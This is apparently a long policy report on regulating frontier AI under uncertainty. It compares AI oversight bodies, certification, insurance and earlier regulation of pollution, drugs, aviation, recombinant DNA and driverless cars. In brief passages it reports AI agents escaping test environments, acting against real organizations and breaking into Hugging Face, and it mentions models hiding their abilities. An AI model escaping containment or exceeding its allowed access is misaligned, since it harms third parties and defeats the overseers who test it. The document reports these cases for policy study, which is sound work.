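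Outsiders may not notice when the institute lacks access. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked which developers had shared their newest models before release. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister answered that the government gives no running commentary on models being tested. There may be good security reasons to withhold results, but the case for withholding the names of companies that refuse access seems weaker.

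### American and European counterparts

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also tests models and relies mainly on voluntary agreements. It has more informal influence than the British institute because the leading developers are American. In the September episode, a request from the White House was apparently enough to interrupt another country's access, which suggests how far that influence extends.

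The European Commission's AI Office has much stronger legal powers. Under the AI Act it can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a general-purpose model, and require access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The FRONTIER Act would create an Office of AI Security in the US Commerce Department. The office would have the rulemaking and oversight duties that the July text gives the new Under Secretary.

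| Body | How it learns about models | What can follow from a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary access | Warnings to the developer, ministers and the public |
| CAISI | Mostly voluntary access | Warnings to the developer and other US agencies |
| EU AI Office | Voluntary reports and legal demands | Orders to reduce the risk, restrictions, fines |
| Proposed Office of AI Security | Company reports and licensed verifiers | New requirements, or an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce |

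A public body may have legal power without technical skill, or the reverse. An office that can demand a model's source code gains little if its staff don't know what to look for, and a skilled laboratory without legal powers depends on companies' willingness to cooperate. Skill probably takes longer to acquire than legal power. The British institute published its first analysis of trends about two years after it began testing. The Office of AI Security would have 180 days to issue its first requirements, so it would probably have to borrow experts from CAISI or hire them from the companies it oversees.

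Countries can share some of the work. Britain's AI Security Institute lets anyone use Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes have adopted it, including the American one, CAISI. The two institutes also jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. Shared tests save money and make results comparable, but if every institute uses the same tests, they may all miss the same danger.

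### Grants, computers and purchases

Governments also pay people outside these institutes. The British institute runs a Challenge Fund for research on resisting misuse and keeping AI systems under human oversight, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. A separate £11 million fund supports new technology for testing AI systems and checking claims about them, known as AI assurance. The Treasury's October package includes a £25 million challenge fund for AI and cybersecurity.

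There is hardly any evidence on how much such grants improve safety. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research spending generates £8 of net benefits in the long run, but that is an average across all fields. Funding also takes time to build expertise. The department's £54 million Global Talent Fund, which recruits leading researchers in any field, had attracted eight by the end of May 2026.

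Safety research could reduce uncertainty about both present and later models, for instance by finding ways to detect a model that hides its abilities. But a research project often takes a year or more and may fail, so grants are a poor response to a model due next month. Governments have to fund the research early because they can't buy the results at short notice.

Public computing power also takes time to build. The UK has committed £1 billion to expand its public AI research computers 20-fold, and one of them, Isambard-AI, opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025. But more computing power doesn't give researchers access to closed models. Researchers without access have to study downloadable models, which may be several months behind the frontier. Giving safety researchers access to closed models might therefore be more useful than giving them more processors, unless they need to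 retrain models or run very large experiments.

Companies can supplement public money with contributions in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, in which the government is investing £100 million. The credits let the lab work with leading models immediately, but they also make it dependent on two companies whose products could create the risks it studies.

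Public purchases can have quicker effects. In two pilots, British officials used frontier models to defend government systems and helped identify and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). This is the clearest measured result of any spending described here, but it doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented, and many of the flaws may have been minor.

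A government can attach conditions to what it buys. It could require AI suppliers to pass an outside evaluation, keep records of what their agents do and report near misses. These conditions would mainly reduce uncertainty about harm, by showing how models behave in real offices and hospitals. They can take effect with the next contract, often without new legislation. How much they can require depends on how much the supplier wants the business. For a developer with annual revenue of £50 billion, a £100 million contract is only 0.2 percent of revenue. The developer may accept a reporting duty to win the contract, but it is unlikely to delay its best model.

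Cavanaugh and Camilleri would use public purchasing to build up the firms that evaluate models. The institute would help set the requirements for evaluating models in critical infrastructure, the UK's national accreditation body would certify firms that meet them, and public buyers could choose from the certified firms. This seems sensible where good evaluators are scarce, since steady demand gives firms a reason to train more. But these firms might then depend on quick approvals for their income, and the institute would have to assign some of its scarce technical staff to the work.

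### Private regulators with public authority

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes leaving most of the oversight to private bodies. It would work roughly like this:

1. The government authorizes and supervises one or more private bodies, each with its own standards and methods.
2. A developer may choose to join one of them.
3. The body checks that the developer meets a heightened standard of care, and certifies it.
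4. In return, the developer is protected from tort suits (claims for compensation) over customers' misuse of its models. It remains liable under other laws, such as those on civil rights.

Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that nobody yet knows which method of oversight is best. Competing private bodies could try several at once. They would oversee whole companies, including models used only internally, because developers now update weights almost weekly and a rule tied to a particular model soon goes out of date. A private body could also pass safety information between rival developers, who might break antitrust law by exchanging it directly.

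The legal protection is the most questionable part. The earlier two-firm example showed that a standard shielding compliant firms from lawsuits can do worse than liability alone. Ball's shield is narrower, and it would not obviously block a case like California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in, where the developer's own agents did the damage. But it would protect a developer whose customer used a model to help build a weapon, which is among the worst harms people fear. The certifier's standard would then have to replace almost all of the pressure that lawsuits provided, and victims might have nobody to sue who could pay.

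Developers would also choose their own certifier, which could favor lenient ones. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but any safeguard depends on someone noticing that a certifier has become lax, which is hard when disasters are rare. Suppose one certifier's clients together have a 1 percent chance of a serious accident each year and another's have a 3 percent chance. The riskier group still has a 74 percent chance of going ten years without a serious accident, compared with 90 percent for the safer group. Developers would see differences in fees and delays much sooner than the difference in safety. The government would need its own experts to inspect the certifiers' work, so the scheme saves less public capacity than it first appears to.

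The system is also optional, and a developer that expects few lawsuits, or couldn't pay for them anyway, has little reason to join. Certification would mainly reduce uncertainty about what participating companies' current models can do, and could give some warning about their next ones if certifiers see internal work. Setting up the system would probably take at least a year or two. For comparison, Illinois allowed about 18 months between passing its law and requiring audits.

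### Insurers as inspectors

An insurer has one advantage over a private certifier because it loses money when it misjudges a company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when this incentive reduces harm. Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.

Insurers can charge riskier companies more, inspect them, refuse to cover those that ignore safety practices, and make policyholders bear part of each loss. They can also reject claims from companies that broke the policy's terms. Some pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules. But insurance creates moral hazard, because a company that no longer bears its own losses has less reason to prevent them. Trout's measure of success, the "net regulatory effect", is positive only if the insurer's efforts to reduce losses outweigh the moral hazard.

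Much depends on how the insurance is priced. In the earlier example, a firm owns 200 but could cause harm of 20,000. Suppose the law requires it to buy 2,000 of cover and caps its liability at that amount, and the insurer charges exactly the expected payout.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Premium | Firm's total cost | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 200 | 200 | 2,000 |
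| Basic | 2 | 5% | 100 | 102 | 1,002 |
| Full | 4.5 | 2% | 40 | 44.5 | 404.5 |
| Extreme | 20 | 1% | 20 | 40 | 220 |

With insurance, the firm's cheapest choice is extreme care instead of full care, and the total social cost falls from 404.5 to 220. Any cover above 1,550 is enough to make extreme care worthwhile, even if the possible harm is greater.

Now suppose the insurer can't tell careful firms from careless ones and charges them all the same premium. The firm saves nothing by taking care, so it takes none, and the total social cost rises to 2,000, far more than with no insurance.

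Trout finds the most room for improvement where other pressures on a firm are weak. These conditions make a positive effect more likely:

- The firm could cause more harm than it can pay for, or expects the government to bail it out.
- An accident would hurt outsiders. Customers can punish a faulty product by leaving, but bystanders can't.
- The possible loss is rare and catastrophic, which makes overconfidence more likely.
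- The insurer has the means and the incentive to inspect its policyholders closely.

Frontier AI meets the first three fairly well. Trout adds that developers are racing for market share and underinvest in safety research because rivals share the benefits. Trout also argues that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet, because ordinary insurers often exclude catastrophes and some have underpriced risks to win customers. Trout therefore recommends a narrow mandate for catastrophic risks, with a single specialized insurer for the few major developers. Ideally, this insurer would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. The law would also ban pure captives, which insure only their parent company, because the risk would effectively stay with the developer.

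A mutual insurer has reason to inspect its members because they pay for each other's accidents. But its owners would be the companies it is supposed to restrain, and they might all prefer lower standards and lower premiums. If cover is compulsory and only one insurer offers it, refusing to cover a company works like denying it a license. Companies would need a way to appeal, and the public would need a way to object when the insurer was too lenient.

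Insurance reduces uncertainty about harm best when there are many claims to study. Catastrophes produce very few, which also makes them hard to price. Insurers would have to learn about them mostly through inspections, which reveal more about a company's present models and safeguards. Critics whom Trout cites found insurers encouraging companies to comply superficially or hide information to avoid liability, and inspections of that kind could make matters worse.

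### The Price-Anderson Act

The closest precedent is American nuclear power. In the 1950s, electricity companies did not want to build reactors without protection from enormous claims, and private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which committed the government to pay up to $500 million on top of the private cover and capped liability for one accident at the total of $560 million.

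The industry has since replaced the government's layer. Each reactor site now carries $500 million of cover from a pool of private insurers. If an accident costs more, the operator of every reactor in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing above that total, and Congress would decide whether to compensate victims for the rest. The law also directs claims to the operator even if a supplier caused the accident, and for the worst accidents victims don't have to prove negligence. Trout thinks rules of this kind, which make one party responsible regardless of fault, work best with regulation by insurance.

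The scheme has paid for the accidents that have happened, including about $71 million in claims from Three Mile Island in 1979. It has never had to cover a disaster on the scale of Fukushima, where compensation has come to several times the American limit. Losses above the cap would fall on victims or taxpayers, so critics reasonably call it a subsidy.

The second layer also rewards care less than it could. Safe and careless operators owe the same contribution per reactor, and neither pays more than a small share of a large loss. Sharing losses gives them a reason to watch one another, though. With five AI companies instead of more than 90 reactors, each would bear a fifth of the shared loss and so have a stronger incentive to be careful. But each company would also need far more money, about $3 billion to match the nuclear industry's second layer and $200 billion to cover its share of a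 $1 trillion disaster.

Congress set up the first version of Price-Anderson when the nuclear industry had few reactors, but operators' contributions didn't completely replace the government's promise to cover damages until 1982. An AI scheme might make this transition faster because its members are richer. But if private insurers again offered too little coverage at the start, the government would have to cover part of the risk, and it would need its own inspectors to assess that risk.

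## What happened when other technologies were regulated under uncertainty?

Regulators of air pollution, new drugs and aircraft also had to write rules before anyone fully understood the dangers. A few arranged in advance to learn more and revise their rules. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) searched for US programs that work this way. They define planned adaptation as committing in advance to review a rule and systematically producing evidence for that review.

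### Few rules come with a plan to revise them

Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all told federal agencies to reexamine their old rules, but only Bush's order left a public record of the results. In 1992, he gave agencies 90 days to find and remove unnecessary rules, but one of his advisers later had difficulty naming specific changes that followed.

McCray and colleagues collected 32 such efforts, including 19 agency programs on the environment, health and safety. They first checked whether each one had happened and had led to substantive changes, and more than half failed that test. Six of the failures were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. In another case, the public nominated 71 rules for reconsideration by 2002, and the White House budget office marked 23 for agencies to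 defend in writing. By 2004 the office had apparently abandoned the exercise.

In other programs, agencies amended or scrapped rules without a concerted effort to find out what the rules had achieved. Some agencies studied their rules but did not revise them in response. The federal highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used the studies to adjust a rule.

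Five of the 32 cases passed the screen. These programs set limits on air pollutants, investigate aircraft safety, monitor drugs after approval, and update nutrition standards for people and for animals. The researchers found their cases by reading reports and asking lawyers and officials, so five out of 32 is only a rough guide to how rare planned adaptation is. Passing the screen shows that a program could learn, but not that it made people safer.

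In these programs, one group assesses the evidence and another decides whether to change the rule. The push for stronger review in the air, drug and aviation cases came from outside the agency, usually from Congress. McCray and colleagues also point out that nobody has a reason to pay for research that might overturn a supposedly permanent decision, whereas a scheduled review creates demand for new evidence.

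Meeting that demand still requires funding. Until 1995, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) provided core funding for the human nutrition reviews, which took place about every five years. After that, the organizers had to find sponsors for each review. Nine government agencies, two of them Canadian, sponsored the 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium.

Regulators and companies both have reasons to resist reviewing existing rules, according to *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC). Established firms have adapted to the current rules and fear that revisions will only make them stricter. Regulators worry that reopening a hard-won rule will look arbitrary and encourage demands for deregulation. Rules can therefore outlive their purpose. For example, when manufacturers began casting metal parts, regulators required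 extra metal as a margin for uncertainty, and they still require it even though engineers now understand casting well. The Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End* similarly argues that interest groups form around a new policy faster than evidence about it arrives.

### How often should a rule be reviewed?

Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University give the most detailed account of scheduled reviews in *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2021), which summarizes their study for a federal advisory body. They found at least 20 US statutes that require a review at a set interval of years, and at least 20 that require one "periodically" or "from time to time". Agencies often fail to comply. They are more likely to comply when the statute gives a number of years, though legislators seldom explain their choice of number. The best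 programs have expert advisory committees and staff who gather data continuously instead of rushing to meet a deadline.

Periodic review is one of several ways to build learning into a rule. *Adaptive Regulation* (2019), Harvard Kennedy School's summary of a talk by Wiener, also lists experiments, learning from differences between places, responding to crises, and adaptive licensing, which grants permission in stages as evidence comes in. An agency has to decide how often to review a rule and whether the rule will adjust automatically or at an official's discretion.

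What a review of a rule can achieve also depends on who conducts it. *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* (Wiener and Bennear, 2019) found that an agency reviewing one of its own rules is well placed to make that rule cheaper but badly placed to achieve much else. The paper's 2021 version separates three goals: checking whether a rule is still relevant, improving it, and learning lessons for regulation in general. An agency that studies a single rule will have trouble learning general lessons because it can't tell whether its forecasts are usually too optimistic.

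Bennear and Wiener advise more frequent reviews when knowledge changes quickly, and less frequent ones when each review costs more. A small model shows how the two considerations combine. Suppose a rule is right on the day of its review, and that the yearly loss from its being out of date then grows by *g* each year. If a review costs *C* and there are *T* years between reviews, the average cost per year is

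$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{gT}{2}$$

This is lowest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{g}}$$

If a review costs $8 million and *g* is $1 million, the agency should review the rule every four years. If the rule goes out of date 16 times as fast, the agency should review it every year. Because reviews cost money, the best review frequency in this model rises only with the square root of the speed of change, whereas Bennear and Wiener suggest that it should rise in direct proportion. The model assumes that rules go out of date gradually. A schedule is less useful when the important information arrives all at once.

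### Air quality: reviews on a schedule

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for six common pollutants in outdoor air, monitors the air and makes sure states reduce emissions enough to comply. In 1977 Congress added, as a last-minute detail, a requirement that the EPA review every limit by the end of 1980 and every five years after that.

EPA's research staff begin a review by summarizing all the evidence on a pollutant's effects. A committee of outside scientists checks the summary before policy officials consider whether to recommend a new limit. McCray and colleagues say this is probably the most fully developed program of planned adaptation.

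Reviews of the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) limits on particulates, the fine solids and droplets in the air, changed which particles the agency regulated. EPA at first regulated all airborne particles together, with visible black smoke in mind. Studies then linked ill health more strongly to the smaller particles, so in 1987 the agency switched to those under 10 micrometers across, and in 1997 it added limits for those under 2.5. If EPA had considered only whether the original limit was too high or too low, it would have missed the more important mistake of measuring all particles together.

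Congress also gave EPA considerably more money for particulate research than the agency had requested, and the National Academy of Sciences helped focus a ten-year program on the questions that mattered for the coming reviews. The large benefits at stake justified the effort. According to figures that McCray and colleagues cite, clean-air rules produced about three quarters of the measured benefits of all US regulation, and particulate control produced 90 percent of those, or roughly two thirds of the total.

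The law called for EPA to review its particulate limits nine times by the end of 2020, but the agency had completed only five reviews, in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, six to ten years apart. Several reviews of the six pollutants began only after opponents sued and courts ordered EPA to proceed. McCray and colleagues suggest that a longer interval between reviews might be adequate, given the pace of the science.

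Average concentrations of fine particles in US air fell by about 40 percent between 2000 and 2020. The reviews did not cause all of the decline, since power companies also replaced coal with cheaper natural gas. The reviews have both tightened and loosened limits, despite the fear that revision only makes rules stricter. But politics still influences the decisions. EPA cut the yearly limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter in 2024, and in November 2025, under a new president, it asked a federal court to strike down its own stricter limit.

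### Accelerated approval: early access in return for later proof

Air regulators can wait for better science because their rules are already in force. Drug regulators face a harder choice, since patients may die while a company gathers evidence. In 1992, after years of pressure from people with AIDS, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious illnesses. A company can sell such a drug if it shrinks tumors or improves another surrogate, meaning an early sign that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if those trials fail to confirm it.

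This was a stronger bargain than the agency's ordinary monitoring, which McCray and colleagues call a weak form of planned adaptation. Ordinary monitoring relied mostly on doctors, who had to suspect the drug, doubt their own choice of treatment, and find time to report the side effect. The scandal over serious side effects from Vioxx, a popular painkiller, led the Institute of Medicine to make 25 proposals in 2006. They included a full review of every new drug after five years on the market, with a separate safety office sharing the decision.

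Researchers have disagreed about how well accelerated approval works, partly because they measure success differently. FDA scientists studied the 93 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs up to May 2017 and judged that later trials had verified a benefit in 55 percent. The agency had withdrawn 5 percent, and the rest were still awaiting confirmation. Bishal Gyawali, Spencer Hey and Aaron Kesselheim then found that only 19 of the same 93 approvals, or 20 percent, had trials showing that patients lived longer. Many of the other confirmations again relied on surrogate measures rather than survival.

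A 2024 paper in the medical journal JAMA by Ian Liu, Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed 46 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years each:

| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still undecided | 7 | 15% |

Trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46. So at least nine drugs received regular approval for uses in which nobody had shown either benefit. These drugs may still have helped patients, because delaying a tumor's growth may have benefits that a short trial can't detect. But the FDA had promised that proof would come later, and it often accepted weaker evidence.

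Companies were also slow to finish their trials. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 278 accelerated approvals since 1992, of which 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials. In 35 of those cases, at least one trial had passed its planned completion date. A drug could also remain on sale for years after failing its trial. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, won approval in 2011 and failed its confirmatory trial in 2019. Its maker contested the FDA's proposal to withdraw it, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

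Congress reformed the FDA's accelerated approval program in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, companies must report their progress about every six months, and the agency can withdraw approval through a faster procedure. The first change is probably the most important, because a company has little reason to finish the trial quickly once it is selling the drug. Recent conversions to regular approval have taken about 3.6 years, so there is still little evidence on drugs approved since the reform.

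### Aviation: learning from every crash

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new type of aircraft before an airline can fly it. Most of what the review checks was learned from accidents. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) go quickly to the scene of every civil crash, work out the probable cause and recommend changes.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, used to belong to the same government department as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 1974 a cargo door failed on a DC-10 near Paris, and the crash killed 346 people. The NTSB had already recommended fixing the door after an earlier failure, and critics accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of resisting its advice. Congress made the NTSB independent in 1975. FAA staff may help with an investigation but take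 no part in deliberations on the cause.

The NTSB can't order anyone to follow its advice, but McCray and colleagues report that by 2010 it had made well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and that the authorities had adopted more than 80 percent of them. Its reputation for competence seems to make up for much of its lack of power. In *Recalibrating Risk*, Wiener (2014) distinguishes standing investigators such as the NTSB from commissions that governments set up after a crisis. A standing body can start work on the day of an accident and compare it with earlier ones.

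A 1974 plane crash led to confidential reporting of near misses in American aviation. A TWA plane hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, which warned its pilots, but nobody warned TWA. After the crash, the FAA set up a national system for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names before sharing them, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report within ten days. NASA has received about two million reports.

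Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash involving a large US passenger airline killed more than one person. Better engines, navigation and training all contributed, so no one can say how much of this record is due to the NTSB and the reporting system.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how certification can fail inside a system that works well overall. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do some checks on its behalf because it has too few engineers to do them all. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. One covered MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down based on data from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not learn of the change.

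A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. The FAA reminded pilots of the correct emergency procedure, and its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. Less than five months after the first crash, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, bringing the total deaths to 346. The FAA grounded the plane three days later, after China and Europe had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

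Oversight failed at several points. The people doing the checks depended on Boeing for their jobs, the FAA lacked information that only Boeing had, and after the first crash officials chose a mild remedy despite an alarming estimate. A December 2020 law dealt mainly with the first two problems by requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who perform delegated checks and requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical software.

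### Recombinant DNA: strict rules first, relaxed later

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Nobody knew whether the new microbes could cause disease. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone the most worrying experiments. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most work could resume under strict precautions.

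NIH turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments and sorted the others into four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities with airlocks. Riskier work also required weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. NIH enforced the guidelines through its grants, which most university biologists needed. Private companies could legally ignore them, though most said they would comply. Congress debated more than a dozen bills that would have covered everyone, but passed none.

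Local government also regulated the research. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT in July 1976 while a panel of residents studied them. The work resumed after about seven months, under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

NIH had intended to revise the guidelines as it learned more. Specialists concluded that the standard laboratory bacterium was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even with added genes. Researchers also put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in January 1979, about two and a half years after issuing them, and by the early 1980s they placed little burden on most experiments. The strict start did not prevent useful products such as human insulin from modified bacteria, which the FDA approved in 1982.

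Nobody has traced an outbreak to this research. This could be because the containment worked or because most of the experiments were never dangerous. The tests support the second explanation, so the strict rules mainly gave people time to find out. They also delayed some scientists' work by a few years. If the danger had been real, the same rules might have prevented a disaster, so it would be a mistake to judge them only by the absence of harm.

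The case also had unusual advantages. The people who understood the risk raised it themselves, and few of them would have lost much money by waiting. One agency paid for much of the research. Scientists could test the main fear on mice in a sealed laboratory.

### Driverless cars in California

California has regulated driverless cars in stages. The Department of Motor Vehicles introduced permits for testing with a human safety driver in 2014, then added permits for driverless testing and public use in 2018. To move from one permit to the next, a company must show that it meets further conditions. It must also report collisions within ten days. A separate state commission decides who may carry paying passengers.

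Some of the early evidence was poor. Companies had to report every year how often test drivers took over from the software, and journalists ranked them by these figures. But companies differed in what they counted, and a company could improve its figure by testing on easy roads. Crash data are more informative, although severe crashes are rare. American drivers cause about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is lower. The same reasoning applies to a model that fails every attempt at a dangerous task.

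Because driverless cars need its permits, the DMV can act before such proof exists. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, both because of how the car had driven and because, the DMV said, Cruise had withheld video of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service the following year.

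In November 2026, California responded more narrowly to Waymo, the market leader. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The restriction covers both public service and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026).

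California's order covered only that state, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second such halt of the year. City rides continued. Waymo said the incidents on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries.

Fortune reported that month that Waymo's cars had been in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, based on the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles. If that is right, taking the cars off city streets as well might have caused more injuries than it prevented. But the figure is an average, and a car that is safer than a human overall can still be dangerous in a construction zone. Because the DMV's permits specify where a company may drive, it could restrict the particular activity that worried it, which is better calibrated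 than choosing between full permission and a total ban.

### What carries over to frontier AI

Speed is the most obvious difference. The table below compares some delays in these cases with a model capability that doubles every three months.

| Case | Delay | Length | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particulates | Shortest time between completed reviews | 6 years | 24 |
| Makena | Failed trial to removal | 4 years | 16 |
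| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' warning to guidelines | 2 years | 8 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | First crash to grounding | 4½ months | 1.5 |
| Waymo | Construction closure to freeway ban | 6 days | Less than 0.1 |

Few capabilities would keep doubling at that pace for six years, but even one or two doublings can make a rule out of date. The fastest responses came from officials who already had the power to act once they had a reason. The DMV, for example, did not have to ask the legislature for a freeway ban. Scheduled reviews suit the parts of an AI law that go out of date slowly, such as the rules on auditors' independence, but incidents or test results are better triggers for reviewing the rest.

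The EU's AI Act relies heavily on scheduled reviews, held every year for prohibited and high-risk uses and every four years for governance. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* criticizes this schedule as far too slow and objects to the European Commission's discretion over whether to propose changes. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) sees discretion as useful because nobody can list in advance all the information that should prompt a change, but finds it unclear what evidence the EU would need before changing its list of high-risk systems. The air-quality program suggests a way to address both concerns. The law could require scientists outside the office that makes the decision to publish a review by a certain date, without prescribing what the office decides.

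California's SB 53 already provides for incident reports and yearly advice to the legislature. But the legislature doesn't have to respond to the advice, and the law has no equivalent of the particulate research program.

Investigators could examine every serious incident at five frontier AI companies in far more depth than doctors can examine every side effect. But having so few companies makes comparisons much harder. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error*, Reeve Bull suggests that agencies learn from the thresholds in their own rules. If a rule exempts firms with revenue below $100 million, for instance, an agency can compare firms at $99 million with firms at $101 million. Frontier AI has too few developers for this. Regulators would also learn less than usual from differences between states' laws, because the same companies operate in every state and may follow the strictest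 law everywhere.

Confidential reporting would also need to change for AI. Removing a pilot's name hides the pilot among tens of thousands of others, but a description of hundreds of agents escaping a test would identify the developer. An AI version could still protect the employee who files the report, but it would have to promise companies leniency instead of anonymity, and only for mistakes they disclose quickly.

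An independent investigator seems easier to copy. *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, which tested whether the aviation model would suit cybersecurity, concluded that the information technology industry had no strong process for drawing lessons from incidents and publishing them. The United States later tried a weak version, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022. It could not compel companies to provide evidence, and it included industry executives. The government dismissed all the board's members in January 2025. METR did a similar job after the break-in at Hugging Face, but as a nonprofit it depends on companies for access. An investigator for AI would need the legal power to obtain records and enough independence to criticize the regulator, which Congress gave the NTSB in 1975.

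Frontier AI also lacks a settled measure of harm. Air regulators can count micrograms and early deaths, and the DMV can count crashes per mile. AI regulators have capability tests, which, like the surrogates in drug approval, are available early but may not predict the outcomes people care about. The record of accelerated approval suggests that, before a model is released, regulators should write down what later evidence would confirm or refute its test results, and the study collecting that evidence should already be running. For a model that scored as safe, the evidence might be the number of unauthorized actions AI agents take per million hours of use, with an agreed figure at which the developer must restrict the model. The history of particulate regulation suggests that regulators should also check at each review whether they are still using the right measure, as well as the right limit.

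The greatest difficulty with learning from accidents is that society has to be able to survive them. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Making Good Use of Adaptive Management*, which is about natural resources, warns against adaptive management when there is only one decision to make or the outcome is irreversible. Publishing the weights of a powerful model meets both conditions, because nobody can withdraw downloaded copies the way the FDA withdrew the drug Makena.

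*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies, with additional measures where extreme outcomes are possible. It advises regulators to specify those outcomes first, then use scenarios to prepare for them. According to the paper, companies will react to rules, for instance by circumventing them, so regulators should plan to cope with harm as well as prevent it.

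For irreversible dangers, recombinant DNA is the most useful precedent because the rules began strict and were relaxed as evidence came in. Frontier AI lacks several of its advantages. Private investors pay for the research, so no single agency can enforce rules by threatening to withdraw grants. The companies could lose a lot by waiting, and rivals abroad may not wait with them. Containment is also less reliable. The biologists could test their worst fear on mice in a sealed room, whereas OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and Britain's AI Security Institute found that its own agents had acted against real organizations. A government that wants to start strictly and relax later would therefore have to make isolated testing trustworthy before relying on the results.

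## Where do instruments undercut one another?

Adding a policy tool can weaken the ones a government already has. A mix that is consistent in Howlett and Rayner's sense avoids this, but a legislator cannot tell from their test which tools will clash.

### Which tools clash, and why

Gunningham and Sinclair, in *Designing Smart Regulation*, a late-1990s article on environmental law, sort combinations of tools into three classes:

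- Complementary in any setting. A pollution limit binds every firm, and a voluntary program encourages willing firms to do better. In the US 33/50 program, companies cut toxic releases voluntarily, often at substantial cost, while the ordinary limits still applied to everyone.
- Counterproductive in any setting. A carbon tax saves money by letting each firm decide how much to cut. A rule that also fixes each firm's energy efficiency takes away that choice and much of the saving.
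- Dependent on context. Often the tools are compatible but the goals are not. Australia adopted policies to preserve biodiversity while other incentives encouraged landowners to clear native vegetation.

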